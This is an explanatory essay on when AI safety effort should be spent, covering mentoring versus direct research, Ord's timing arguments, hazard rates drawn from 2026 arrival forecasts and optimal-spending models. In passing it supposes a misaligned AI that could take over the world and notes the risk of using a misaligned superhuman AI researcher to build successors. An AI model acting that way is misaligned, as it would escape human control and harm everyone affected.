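# How field growth, mentoring limits and uncertain AI arrival shape the timing of AI safety effort

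## What is an effort profile, and why does the timing of safety work matter?

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including human extinction. At some point, AI may become so capable that further human safety work no longer changes the outcome. We call that point arrival, and its unknown date T. An effort profile is a plan for how much effort the field will put in at each date if AI has not yet arrived.

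A senior researcher faces the planning problem when choosing between doing research this year and training two newcomers who will do research later. Marius Hobbhahn (2022), in *What is the right ratio between mentorship and direct work*, put this question to the effective altruism community, which tries to do as much good as it can with limited resources. Hobbhahn wrote that long-run growth seems to need some senior people who mostly mentor, but that the next pandemic or AI risk could arrive before the community has grown. In late 2025, MATS Research, which runs a fellowship for new AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that technical organisations still lack senior people who can supervise, and that each senior person can take on only a limited number of juniors before quality drops.

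An example with invented numbers illustrates the choice. Suppose a senior researcher gives up one year of research to train two people. The newcomers start producing research L years after the training begins, and each then produces a fraction q of what the senior researcher would. Together they add 2q researcher-years of work per year, so they make up for the lost year L + 1/(2q) years after the training begins. This takes 18 months if the lag is one year and the newcomers are as productive as the senior researcher, and four years if the lag is three years and they are half as productive. If the AI arrives sooner, the researcher should have done the research instead.

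An hour of mentoring may displace less than an hour of research. In a reply to Hobbhahn, Amber Dawn noted that people often report only two to five hours of hard thinking in a day, which leaves time for mentoring that research would not have used. But Ben Snodin pointed out that one more meeting can be very disruptive for someone whose week is otherwise clear. A few hours of mentoring might take almost no time from research, but training two people to work independently takes more than a researcher's spare hours.

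### Three shapes

A front-loaded profile falls from the start. A hump-shaped profile rises and then falls. A rising profile climbs until the AI arrives. Here is a made-up example of each, in researcher-years. Every column adds up to 30.

| Year | Front-loaded | Hump-shaped | Rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 10 |

The plans' totals are equal only if the field gets all five years. If the AI arrives at the end of year 2, the field has done 18 researcher-years of work under the front-loaded plan, 10 under the hump-shaped plan and 6 under the rising one. If it arrives a year later, the totals are 24, 20 and 12.

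The later rows apply only if the AI has not yet arrived. A field with a hump-shaped plan cuts back in year 4 only if it reaches year 4 without the AI. A field with a rising plan has no scheduled peak, because its effort grows each year until the AI arrives. Its busiest year is therefore the last one before the arrival.

### Headcount, direct research and growth effort

"Effort" in that table could mean several things, and the shape of a plan depends on which one a person counts. Total headcount is the number of people in the field. Direct research is work that adds to safety knowledge. Growth effort is mentoring, recruiting and other work that enlarges the field. Take a field of 100 people in which every two person-years of growth effort add one person by the following year (again, invented numbers):

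| Year | Headcount | Share on growth | Growth effort (person-years) | Direct research (person-years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60% | 60 | 40 |
| 2 | 130 | 40% | 52 | 78 |
| 3 | 156 | 23% | 36 | 120 |
| 4 | 174 | 11% | 20 | 154 |
| 5 | 184 | 0% | 0 | 184 |

Effort on growing the field is concentrated in the early years, while direct research rises every year. Direct research grows 4.6-fold even though headcount less than doubles, because people move from teaching to research while others join the field. The field's effort is therefore winding down if measured by its training budget but rising steeply if measured by research output.

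The share and the amount can also move in opposite directions. If the field had kept 50% of its people on growth in year 2, growth effort would have risen from 60 to 65 person-years while its share fell.

Headcount is the easiest of these quantities to measure and probably the most misleading. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, an overview from spring 2026, estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish AI safety research fellowships that year, and reports that senior researchers who could mentor them are hard to find. Those graduates raise the headcount immediately, but they add to direct research only once they can work without much help. Until then, they take up senior researchers' time that could have gone to research.

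### Ord's argument about what belongs when

The idea that different kinds of work are best done at different times goes back at least to Toby Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). Ord was then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied existential risks, meaning threats of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. He named one effect that favours later work and four that favour earlier work.

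Nearsightedness is the effect that favours waiting. The further off a threat is, the harder it is to see its form, its likelihood and the best way to tackle it. Ord imagined someone who spends a decade on making self-improving AI safer. She might then learn that AI was not the biggest risk, that she had picked the wrong part of the problem, that mainstream AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that policy mattered more. She did nothing foolish, but a later start would have avoided this bad luck. If nearsightedness were the only effect, an hour of work would be worth more the later it was done.

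Course setting, by contrast, favors early work. If a field is heading in the wrong direction, for instance by training narrow specialists when it needs generalists, it wastes more effort each year until it changes course.

Self-improvement also favours early effort. By self-improvement, Ord meant lasting gains in ability that need little upkeep. A degree is worth more at the start of a career than near its end, and an organisation likewise benefits more if it becomes more efficient, or less likely to collapse, early on.

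Growth is work that increases the labour available later. Money in a bank or the stock market might earn a few percent a year after inflation, enough to buy twice as much labour in two or three decades. A movement can grow much faster, because some of the people who join will recruit others. Ord thought double-digit percentage growth was possible until the movement had reached the people easiest to interest, after which growth would level off. He estimated that an early hour of movement building "could very well produce a hundred extra hours" later. He also listed reasons to hold back, since fast growth can dilute a movement, change its values or make it more likely to fall apart.

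The hundredfold figure depends heavily on how long growth compounds. Ord was thinking of 25 to 35 years, which would require growth of roughly 14 to 20% a year. Over 12 years, the same rates turn one hour into only five to nine hours. Twelve years is about the time between Ord's newest essay on timing, from March 2026, and 2038, the essay's median date for AI that transforms the world.

Ord's last reason to start early, and the one he was least sure of, was serial depth. Some research has to happen in sequence, as builders must finish one storey of a skyscraper before they start the next, so adding people does not speed it up by much. But in the business examples Ord knew of, lead times seemed to be a couple of years at most. Serial depth is therefore a reason to start some work before the final year, but only a weak reason to start decades ahead.

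He concluded that course setting, self-improvement and growth should come early, along with building general-purpose resources such as money and influence, which keep their value whichever problem turns out to matter. Direct work on specific risks should come later, but early enough to complete any steps that must happen in order. Career advice might shift over the decades in the same way, from movement building to gathering flexible resources to specialist technical work.

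Ord roughly estimated that specific research done early could plausibly have less than a tenth of the expected value it would have later, while labour spent early on growth or on a better direction could plausibly produce ten times as much value. He did not derive either number or say what the "ten times" is measured against. Early growth work would be worth ten times as much as early specific research if that is the baseline, but over a hundred times as much if the baseline is specific research done later.

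The essay relied on the forecasts of its day. In a survey of 174 experts, the median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, and 2050 among a subgroup of leading AI researchers. A long wait strengthens Ord's conclusion, and a much shorter one weakens it, because a longer wait makes nearsightedness worse and gives growth more time to produce benefits.

Ord still saw value in some early research because it can show whether a risk is credible, win academic respect that later draws in many more people, and give a young movement something concrete to gather around. He treated these benefits as contributions to course setting or growth. A commenter on the 2014 forum version argued further that people learn things from concrete research that no amount of planning would teach them, and that a movement that puts the research off may disband before it gets to it.

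Ord later added a stronger argument for early research, which doesn't depend on growth and which he credited to his colleague Owen Cotton-Barratt. If AI comes early, few people will have worked on the problem, so each extra hour counts for more. Today's researchers are also the only ones who can help in that case, whereas a late arrival leaves time for many others to contribute. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, compared work aimed at AI within 20 years with work aimed at AI 20 to 70 years away, using median guesses from a handful of the institute's researchers. They thought early arrival was only 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, but that present work on the early problem was 1.5 times as well targeted. They also expected the late problem to receive ten times the total resources. Multiplying gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so extra work on the early problem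 was worth about three times as much. A second model assumed that work compounds, and this change alone made work on the late problem worth about 1.5 times as much as work on the early one. The guesses also varied so much between people that swapping one person's for another's could reverse the result.

In his March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord still lists training students among the projects that can have very large benefits after some years, and thinks people in the field probably underrate such projects. He now also gives weight to the likelihood that safety is more neglected today than it will be later, which raises the value of direct work now. It remains unsettled whether the last decade got the balance between growth and research right. In January 2026 Toby Tremlett revived the 2014 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum with a poll on whether the community should have put more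 into growth and less into research. One commenter who said yes conceded that this meant questioning "a pretty marked success".

Ord ended the 2014 essay by saying that quantitative models might bring big gains. Any such model needs a way to describe uncertainty about when AI will arrive.

### Describing an uncertain arrival date

In a 2026 essay, Ord gives the example of a new book, which takes about five years to affect the world. He puts the chance of transformative AI arriving within five years at about 1 in 5, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would have if there were no deadline. That 80% is the survival probability S(5), where S(t) is the chance that transformative AI has not arrived by date t.

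The arrival density p(t) is the chance per year of arrival at date t, as seen from today. The hazard h(t) is the chance per year of arrival at date t given that the AI has not arrived before then, which equals p(t)/S(t). The expected remaining time m(t) is the average wait from date t, given no arrival by then. The table uses an invented example in which the AI is certain to arrive within five years, on average halfway through whichever year it arrives in.

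| Year | S at start of year | p, chance of arrival in the year | h, same chance given no arrival before | m at start of year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 10% | 10% | 2.6 years |
| 2 | 90% | 25% | 28% | 1.8 years |
| 3 | 65% | 30% | 46% | 1.3 years |
| 4 | 35% | 20% | 57% | 0.9 years |
| 5 | 15% | 15% | 100% | 0.5 years |

Density and hazard are easy to mix up, and they can move in opposite directions. Seen from today, year 3 is the likeliest, and the density falls after it. The hazard goes on rising, because anyone who reaches year 4 can cross off the first three years. (The 100% in the last row only reflects the assumption that year 5 is the limit.)

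Engineers who study when machines fail call m(t) the mean residual life. It equals the area under the survival curve from t onwards, divided by S(t). *Limiting Behaviour of the Mean Residual Life* cites Muth's 1977 remark that the hazard depends only on the present instant, whereas the mean residual life depends on the whole future. The two can therefore give different impressions of urgency. The average remaining wait can also grow as the years pass. Suppose the AI will come in exactly 2 years or exactly 50, with even odds. The average wait today is 26 years. If year 3 passes without it, the average wait is 47 years.

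We can use these quantities to compare the three schedules from earlier. A year's work counts only if the AI has not arrived by the end of that year, so we multiply each year's work by the probability that it hasn't. With the odds in the table, the front-loaded plan averages 16.9 researcher-years before arrival, the hump-shaped plan 11.8 and the rising plan 7.7. This does not mean every field should front-load, because a field with two researchers today cannot put in ten researcher-years this year and, if Ord is right about nearsightedness, the early years are worth less than the later ones.

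Finding the best schedule under limits like these is an optimal control problem. A planner chooses how to vary something over time, such as the share of the field that trains newcomers, to best achieve a stated goal. The plan has to obey rules for how each year's choices affect later years, such as how many researchers this year's mentoring adds to next year's field.

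## Does the chance of AI arriving rise over time?

Forecasters publish dates, such as the year by which they give AI a 50% chance of arriving, but seldom publish hazards. Two dates from the same forecast, with different probabilities, are enough to calculate the average hazard between them.

The hazard p(t)/S(t) is also the downward slope of ln S(t), because p(t) is the rate at which S(t) falls. Adding up the hazard from date a to date b therefore gives ln S(a) − ln S(b), and dividing by the number of years gives

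average hazard from a to b = ln[S(a)/S(b)] / (b − a).

In Ord's forecast from March 2026, the chance that AI has not yet arrived is about 80% at year 5 and 50% at year 12, so the average hazard between those dates is ln(0.8/0.5)/7 = 0.067, or 6.7% a year. This is a continuous rate, so it differs a little from the year-by-year chances in the earlier table. For example, a steady rate of 10% a year gives a 9.5% chance of arrival within the year, and a rate of 92% gives a 60% chance.

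### What the forecasts of 2026 imply

Four forecasts from 2026 give enough dates to show the hazard changing. Ord's 80% interval of 3 to 100 years adds two points to his survival curve: a 90% chance that AI has not arrived by year 3, and a 10% chance that it has not arrived by year 100.

In the same essay, Ord divided a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo into US presidential terms. Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher and co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. The probabilities were 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later.

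The longest forecast comes from a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveyed AI experts in April and May. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If that happens, the experts' quartile dates are 2039, 2050 and 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives chances of 20%, 40% and 60% by those years. (This is approximate, because it combines the medians of two separate questions.)

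The fourth is by Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*. In August he put the chance of an "Automated Coder" arriving by January 2030 at 60%, and by January 2035 at 80%.

| Forecast | Milestone | Average hazard per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ord | Transformative AI | 3.5% (years 0–3), 5.9% (3–5), 6.7% (5–12), 1.8% (12–100) |
| Kokotajlo, from Ord | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 12% (to January 2029), 17% (2029–33), 11% (2033–37) |
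| Halstead, AI Futures Project | Automated Coder | 27% (to January 2030), 14% (2030–35) |
| Expert panel | AGI | 1.7% (2026–39), 2.6% (2039–50), 2.7% (2050–65), 2.0% (2065–2100) |

The hazard rises and then falls in three of the four forecasts. Halstead's only falls, but his first period lasts more than three years and could easily hide a rise. The forecasts disagree far more about when the hazard peaks. Kokotajlo's is highest from 2029 to 2033, while the panel's is highest after 2050 and changes so little that a constant would describe it almost as well.

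The panel's quartile dates apply only if AGI arrives before 2100. Ignoring the 20% chance that it doesn't gives hazards of 2.2%, 3.7% and 4.6% for the first three periods. The hazard then appears to keep rising, but it has to rise in this calculation, which assumes that AGI is certain by 2100.

Newer forecasts put AI's arrival much sooner but cover fewer dates. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outdo top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The start of 2028 was less than 14 months away, so the implied hazard is between 38% and 92% a year. Kokotajlo is a co-author of the update, and his odds in Ord's essay had implied 12% a year for a nearly identical milestone. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median answer to *When will the first general AI system be devised* was 15 April 2030 in early December,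 which implies an average hazard of 21% a year until then. A forecast for a single date cannot show whether the hazard is rising.

### Which milestones would end human safety work

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, distinguishes the time until an AI has particular abilities from the time until the "Point of No Return", when human decisions can no longer change the outcome. The Point of No Return is nearly the same as arrival, but the forecasts in the table are all for when an AI will have particular abilities.

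The closest milestone is Ord's, which is AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that at least doubles the speed of scientific progress. In an interview with Wiblin (2026) recorded in July, he called it "the deadline for alignment" and kept his median arrival date at 2038.

An Automated Coder is AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. People could still do safety research after that, probably faster than before, so this milestone is clearly too early to mark the end of useful human safety work. The case is less clear for a "Superhuman AI Researcher", when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The next step is AI that beats top experts at virtually everything. It would beat them at safety research too, so human work would then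 add little.

The window for safety work could close before top-expert AI arrives. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would put people in an extremely bad position. If they are right, the dates for the superhuman researcher matter more to a safety planner than the dates for top-expert AI.

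AGI as the panel defines it could come either before or after arrival. It has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The best safety researchers might still have something to add at that point. But the panel dates AGI to when most panellists agree that it exists, which could be well after a company has built it.

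### Three hazard shapes

Modellers usually fit a smooth curve to a few possible arrival dates. Their choice of curve determines how the hazard, the chance of AI arriving in a given year if it hasn't already, changes in later years. It can also determine whether planned effort peaks before the expected arrival date.

The simplest choice is a constant hazard c, which gives S(t) = e^(−ct). The expected remaining time is then 1/c, however long people have already waited.

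The Weibull family has S(t) = exp[−(t/L)^k], where L stretches the curve in time and k sets its shape. Its hazard is (k/L)(t/L)^(k−1). The hazard is constant when k = 1, falls when k is below 1, and rises forever when k is above 1. When k = 2, it is 2t/L², which rises linearly from zero.

In the log-normal family, the logarithm of the arrival time follows a bell curve. The hazard starts at zero, climbs to a peak and then declines towards zero. It declines because the step from 20 years to 40 is the same size on a logarithmic scale as the step from 1 year to 2, so a similar share of probability is spread over many more years.

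The next table uses a Weibull curve and a log-normal curve, each with Ord's median of 12 years. The Weibull has k = 2, which makes L 14.4 years, and the log-normal has a standard deviation of 1 on the logarithmic scale.

| | Constant | Weibull, k = 2 | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard at year 1 | 5.8% | 1.0% | 1.8% |
| Hazard at year 5 | 5.8% | 4.8% | 6.7% |
| Hazard at year 12 | 5.8% | 11.6% | 6.6% |
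| Hazard at year 30 | 5.8% | 28.9% | 4.9% |
| Chance of arrival by year 5 | 25% | 11% | 19% |
| Chance of no arrival by year 30 | 18% | 1% | 18% |

The log-normal best matches Ord's 1 in 5 chance of arrival within five years. Its hazard peaks at about 7% between years 7 and 8, well before the median date. But even the log-normal gives only a 2% chance of no arrival within a century, compared with Ord's 10%. No single Weibull fits Ord's estimates either. His 10% and 50% points imply a shape parameter of k = 1.36, which means a rising hazard, while his 50% and 90% points imply k = 0.57, which means a falling one.

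Data rarely determine which family to use. In February, Ord discussed an analysis by Gus Hamilton of how often AI agents fail as their tasks get longer, a problem with the same mathematics. Weibull and log-logistic curves fitted the data about equally well, but the longest task that agents could complete 99% of the time was a twentieth as long on the Weibull curve. Choosing a family is harder for forecasts of AI arrival, because there are only a few quantiles to fit and the event has never happened.

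### Why the hazard might rise

Suppose the AI arrives when capability, measured in points on some scale, crosses an unknown threshold. The hazard is then the chance that the next point crosses it, multiplied by the number of points gained per year. If each new point carries a 0.5% chance, gaining 15 points a year makes the hazard 7.5%, and gaining 29 points a year makes it 14.5%. Faster progress raises the hazard even if nobody learns more about where the threshold lies.

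The 15 and 29 come from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which spent 11 weeks studying progress inside Anthropic and published its results on 5 November. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the combined test score of Anthropic's models rose by about 15 points a year until October 2025 and by about 29 a year after that. METR estimated that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about how hard the test questions were, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

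More computing power and more researchers can speed up AI progress, but they need outside money. AI that does AI research can speed up its own improvement, since better models produce better models sooner. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, but stressed that this was very uncertain. If progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of that much acceleration by November was under 4% even under the AI Futures Project's most aggressive model. The group then extrapolated the recent pace with no further speed-up and still got a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027.

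METR's report is weaker evidence about AI's arrival than about AI research. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) points out that the report covers only the automation of AI research. People who expect a long wait mostly doubt the next step, from superhuman AI researchers to AI that beats experts at everything, because that step may need data from fields where collecting it is slow. Tadepalli also thinks computing power for experiments probably drove much of the acceleration. If so, less of the acceleration is self-reinforcing. METR concluded that faster growth in training compute could not explain the acceleration, but the public version of its report leaves out the evidence.

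### Why it might fall later

In the same threshold model, one way the hazard can fall is if progress slows. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) wrote in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that they expected growth in training compute and in the number of human researchers to slow, not counting AI's own contribution to research. Replying to a reader, the AI Futures Project gave slower growth in compute and labour as one reason its forecasts have a long tail of late dates. If AI takes over most of the research, a shortage of human researchers will matter less, but experiments will still need chips.

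The hazard can also fall without anything in the world slowing down, because time without arrival is evidence for slower views. Suppose someone gives equal credence to a fast view, on which the hazard is a constant 50% a year, and a slow view, on which it is a constant 5%. The hazard today is the average, 27.5%. The probability of five years without arrival is e^(−2.5) = 8.2% on the fast view and 77.9% on the slow view. After five such years, credence in the fast view drops from 50% to 8.2/(8.2 + 77.9) = 9.5%, and the hazard becomes 0.095 × 50% + 0.905 × 5% = 9.3%. The expected wait lengthens from 11 years to about 18.

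Real acceleration works against this effect. At any moment, the overall hazard changes at a rate equal to the average slope of the separate views' hazards minus the variance between those hazards, with each view weighted by its current credence. Disagreement therefore always pulls the overall hazard down, and it can fall for several years even while the hazard on every view is rising. If both hazards in the example grow by a continuous 20% a year, the overall hazard hardly moves at first, falls to about 16% by year 5 and then rises for good, because the fast view has little credence left by then and the slow view's hazard is still growing.

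A group's forecast can have a falling hazard for this reason alone, even if each member expects the hazard to rise.

Doubt about a model has a similar effect. Halstead's model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. This reduces the annual hazard from about 35% to 27% before 2030 and from about 22% to 14% after 2030, so the hazard falls proportionally more in the later period.

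Forecasters also learn from the news, which can outweigh the fact that AI has not yet arrived. In early 2025, the Metaculus community gave general AI a 25% chance of arriving by October 2026, 50% by April 2030 and 75% by April 2038. If the forecasters had since learned only that it had not arrived by December 2026, their median should have moved to about late 2033, but it moved by 11 days. What they saw in those two years offset a delay of roughly three and a half years, though some of this may reflect the few hundred people who joined in the meantime.

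Individuals' forecasts change even faster. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. In February, he and Lifland judged progress on measurable quantities to be about 65% as fast as in *AI 2027*. By November, their group calculated that AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the scenario, though the two comparisons use different measures. A hazard curve estimated today will probably need revision within the year.

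### Short timelines and broad ones

Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that people should spread their probability for AI's arrival over a wide range of dates, rather than hold short or long timelines. Well-informed experts continue to disagree as evidence comes in, so anyone who makes a narrow forecast must give very little weight to the chance that their peers have better judgment. Most of those experts also give wide ranges. When Ord wrote, even Kokotajlo, a leading proponent of short timelines, had an 80% interval that ran from 2027 to beyond 2050.

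The argument is sound, but it does not determine how much weight each expert should get. Track records suggest that AI will arrive sooner than the panel forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters (people with strong records in predicting world events) and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. In the panel's own survey, for example, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would manage 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success. METR had already measured a model at 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May.

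AI has beaten expectations on software tasks for 18 months, but that does not show how far away the threshold is. Ord told Wiblin that he could not rule out arrival within nine months and that it could also take until the late 2030s or beyond. METR's report came four months later and gives some reason to raise his probabilities for early arrival. It gives little reason to cut those for late arrival to zero, since the doubts about the step after automated research remain. Mowshowitz, who expects faster progress than Ord, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He considers a plan bad if it needs more time than that, and also if it fails when the wait is longer.

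Ord wants governments to do more to prepare for early arrival, but suspects that people already working on AI risk may be planning too heavily around it. He guesses that in about half of cases, someone whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should still stick with it after accounting for when AI might arrive.

That guess depends heavily on the hazard. A project that produces results in five years keeps about 92% of its value on the panel's numbers, 80% on Ord's and 50% on Kokotajlo's from March. To beat work that produces results immediately, it would have to be worth 1.1, 1.25 or 2 times as much, respectively. On the November forecast, it loses 35–65% of its value by the start of 2028, when more than half of the five years remain.

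## Why does planned spending rise and then fall?

The chance that AI arrives soon is a reason to spend early. The main reason to spend later is that unspent money can grow. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a large model of this choice for people who fund safety work. In an appendix they strip it down to two rules:

M′ = rM − x

R′ = x^η

M is the money left in the fund, x is spending per year, and R is the stock of safety research. M′ and R′ are the yearly rates at which M and R change. Unspent money grows at the rate r. The returns exponent η is between 0 and 1, so each extra dollar spent in a given year buys less research than the one before. Cook and Corlouer guess that η is 0.3 for research, so doubling spending buys only 23% more research.

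The model fits money better than people, because a dollar can be spent only once, while a researcher who works this year can work again next year.

### Deriving the rule

Suppose the funder wants as much research as possible to exist when the AI arrives. Spending at date t helps only if the AI has not arrived by then, which has probability S(t). The expected stock of research at arrival is therefore

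R(0) + ∫ S(t) x(t)^η dt, taken over all dates from today onwards.

S(t) falls over time, so early effort counts in more futures than late effort does.

Late effort is cheaper, though. A dollar for date t requires only e^(−rt) dollars today, because the money grows in the meantime. The fund can pay for any plan that satisfies

∫ e^(−rt) x(t) dt = M(0).

Now consider one more dollar at date t. It buys ηx^(η−1) of extra research, which counts with probability S(t), and it takes e^(−rt) out of today's fund. In the best plan, the expected research per dollar of today's money has to be the same at every date. If it were higher in year 6 than in year 2, the funder could do better by moving money from year 2 to year 6. So, for some constant K,

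S(t) · ηx(t)^(η−1) · e^(rt) = K.

Solving for x gives

x(t) = A · [S(t)e^(rt)]^(1/(1−η)),

where the size of the fund determines the constant A. Taking logarithms turns this into ln x = ln A + [ln S(t) + rt]/(1−η). The slope of ln S(t) is minus the hazard, so

**growth rate of effort = (r − h(t))/(1 − η).**

Effort rises while the hazard is below the growth rate of money (r), peaks when the two are equal, and falls once the hazard exceeds r. Effort therefore rises and then falls only if the hazard starts below r and later passes it.

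Money held back for a year grows, but by then it may be too late to use it. If money grows at 10% a year and the hazard (the yearly risk of being too late) is 6%, waiting gains about 4% on average. The funder should keep moving money into next year until diminishing returns there cancel the gain. With η = 0.5, that happens when next year's spending is 8% higher than this year's, since 4%/(1 − 0.5) = 8%. If the hazard is 14% instead, waiting loses about 4%, and spending should fall by 8% a year.

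Whether spending is rising or falling at any moment depends only on the hazard at that moment, but the level of spending depends on the whole survival curve, because the fund has to cover every later year in which the AI might not have arrived.

### The same rule in household saving

The economist Menahem Yaari derived this rule in 1965 for people who don't know how long they will live, and *Optimal Retirement Consumption with a Stochastic Force of Mortality* (Huang, Milevsky and Salisbury, 2012) goes through it step by step. A retiree's spending should grow at the rate (r − ρ − λ)/γ, where ρ is impatience, λ is the death rate at that age, and γ measures how quickly extra spending loses its value. Setting ρ = 0 and γ = 1 − η gives the rule for safety work.

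Research spending should respond to risk much more strongly than a retiree's spending does. Huang and colleagues use γ = 4 for a 65-year-old with $100 of savings, whose spending falls from $4.61 a year to $2.18 at age 100, even though only 5% of people live that long. For research with η = 0.5, γ is only 0.5. If a research fund faced the same survival odds and earned no return, its spending would fall to 0.25% of the starting level over the same period. Retirees smooth their spending because a very poor year is terrible for them, whereas the only harm from a year with little research is that it adds little to the total.

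The household version can also produce a hump. *Consumption Over the Life Cycle* (Hansen and İmrohoroğlu, 2006) gives a simple example in which the yearly interest rate is 2 percentage points higher than the rate of impatience. Spending rises until the yearly chance of death reaches about 2%, then falls. The hump disappears if people can put all their savings into annuities, which pay an income until death, because annuities pay survivors enough extra to make up for the risk of dying. Similarly, a safety funder cuts back because money left over when the AI arrives is wasted, and would have no reason to do so if it could earn r + h until then.

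(Real household spending does peak, at age 52 in one estimate that Hansen and İmrohoroğlu cite, but family size and limits on borrowing may also contribute. The data are therefore weak support for the mechanism, though the mathematics doesn't depend on them.)

*Optimal Project Management* (Bonatti, Cetemen and Toikka, 2026) models a team working towards a fixed target with no deadline, where the cost of effort rises with its square. With no hazard to make effort peak, it grows on average at the interest rate until the team finishes or gives up. The rule above gives the same result when h = 0 and η = 0.5. Spending grows at 2r, so research, which is the square root of spending, grows at r.

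### When the hazard is constant

If the hazard is a constant c, effort grows or shrinks at the steady rate (r − c)/(1 − η). Putting this into the budget shows that the funder should spend a fixed share of the remaining money each year:

share spent per year = (c − ηr)/(1 − η).

*An elementary approach to the Merton problem* (Herdegen, Hobson and Jerome, 2020) proves that a fixed share beats every other plan in a more general problem, where an investor can also buy a risky asset. The proof requires a positive share, so c must exceed ηr. The results below are for r = 10% and η = 0.3, so ηr is 3%.

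| Constant hazard | Share of remaining money spent per year | Effort until arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 17.1% | Falls 7.1% a year |
| 10% | 10% | Stays level |
| 6% | 4.3% | Rises 5.7% a year |
| 4% | 1.4% | Rises 8.6% a year |
| 3% or less | No best plan | No best plan |

Between 3% and 10%, effort rises until the AI arrives. The funder spends less than the fund earns, so both the fund and the spending keep growing.

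If the hazard is 3% or less, the funder can improve any plan by waiting longer. Suppose the hazard is 2% and the funder saves everything for 50 years before spending. The fund is then 148 times as large, which buys 4.5 times as much research (148^0.3 = 4.5). The chance that the AI has not arrived by then is 37%. Multiplying 4.5 by 0.37 gives 1.65, so waiting raises expected research by 65%. Waiting another 50 years raises it by another 65%, and so on without end, so a funder who always follows this reasoning never spends anything.

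At the threshold, a long wait neither increases nor reduces expected research, but there is still no best plan. Splitting the fund's present value equally over N years gives N^(1−η) times as much expected research as spending it all in one year, so a longer spread is always better. *Optimal Consumption Problem in a Diffusion Short-Rate Model* (2009) has the same boundary for an investor, for whom some spending plan has infinite value if the discount rate is at or below the equivalent of ηr.

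This can happen with realistic numbers. The hazards implied by the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel never went above 2.7% a year. If a hazard that low and 10% growth in money both lasted forever, no best plan would exist.

I would not take this as advice to save for centuries, and nobody should.

Almost all of the expected research comes from unlikely futures in which AI arrives very late and the fund is enormous. In the model, each extra unit of research in those futures counts as much as the first, even though the safety problem would probably be solved or hopeless by then.

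### Long tails and three remedies

A best plan may not exist even if the hazard is high today. In the earlier example of a fast view and a slow view, the overall hazard starts at 27.5% but drifts down towards 5%. If money grows at 20% and η = 0.3, the threshold is 6%. The hazard eventually falls below this threshold, so no best plan exists.

Log-normal timelines always cause this problem if money compounds forever, because their hazard eventually drops below any positive threshold. With the log-normal curve fitted earlier to Ord's 12-year median, and money growing at 5%, effort under the rule rises for two and a half years, falls until about year 28, and then rises forever. No fund can pay for that last stretch, however little it spends at the start. If money grows faster than about 7%, the hazard's peak, effort never falls.

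Modellers can avoid the problem by ignoring everything after some date. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, which uses log-normal timelines, stops after two centuries to keep the calculation manageable. A cut-off guarantees an answer, but the answer can depend heavily on the date chosen. With a constant hazard of 2%, growth of 10% and η = 0.3, a funder should start by spending 0.76% of the fund a year if the cut-off is 74 years away, but 0.09% if it is 200 years away.

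A discount rate d has a better justification, because another catastrophe might make the work useless or someone else might solve the problem first. These risks add d to the hazard rate h, so effort grows at (r − h − d)/(1 − η). With log-normal timelines, a best plan exists if d is greater than ηr.

The third remedy is to let growth slow, as it probably will. Cook and Corlouer start with 20% growth, based on the effective altruism community's wealth, which rose from $10 billion in 2015 to $32.3 billion in 2022. More than half of the later figure was Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune, which vanished when his cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed within weeks of their post. If growth eventually stops, log-normal timelines cause no problem. If it only slows to a lower permanent rate, the threshold falls but does not disappear.

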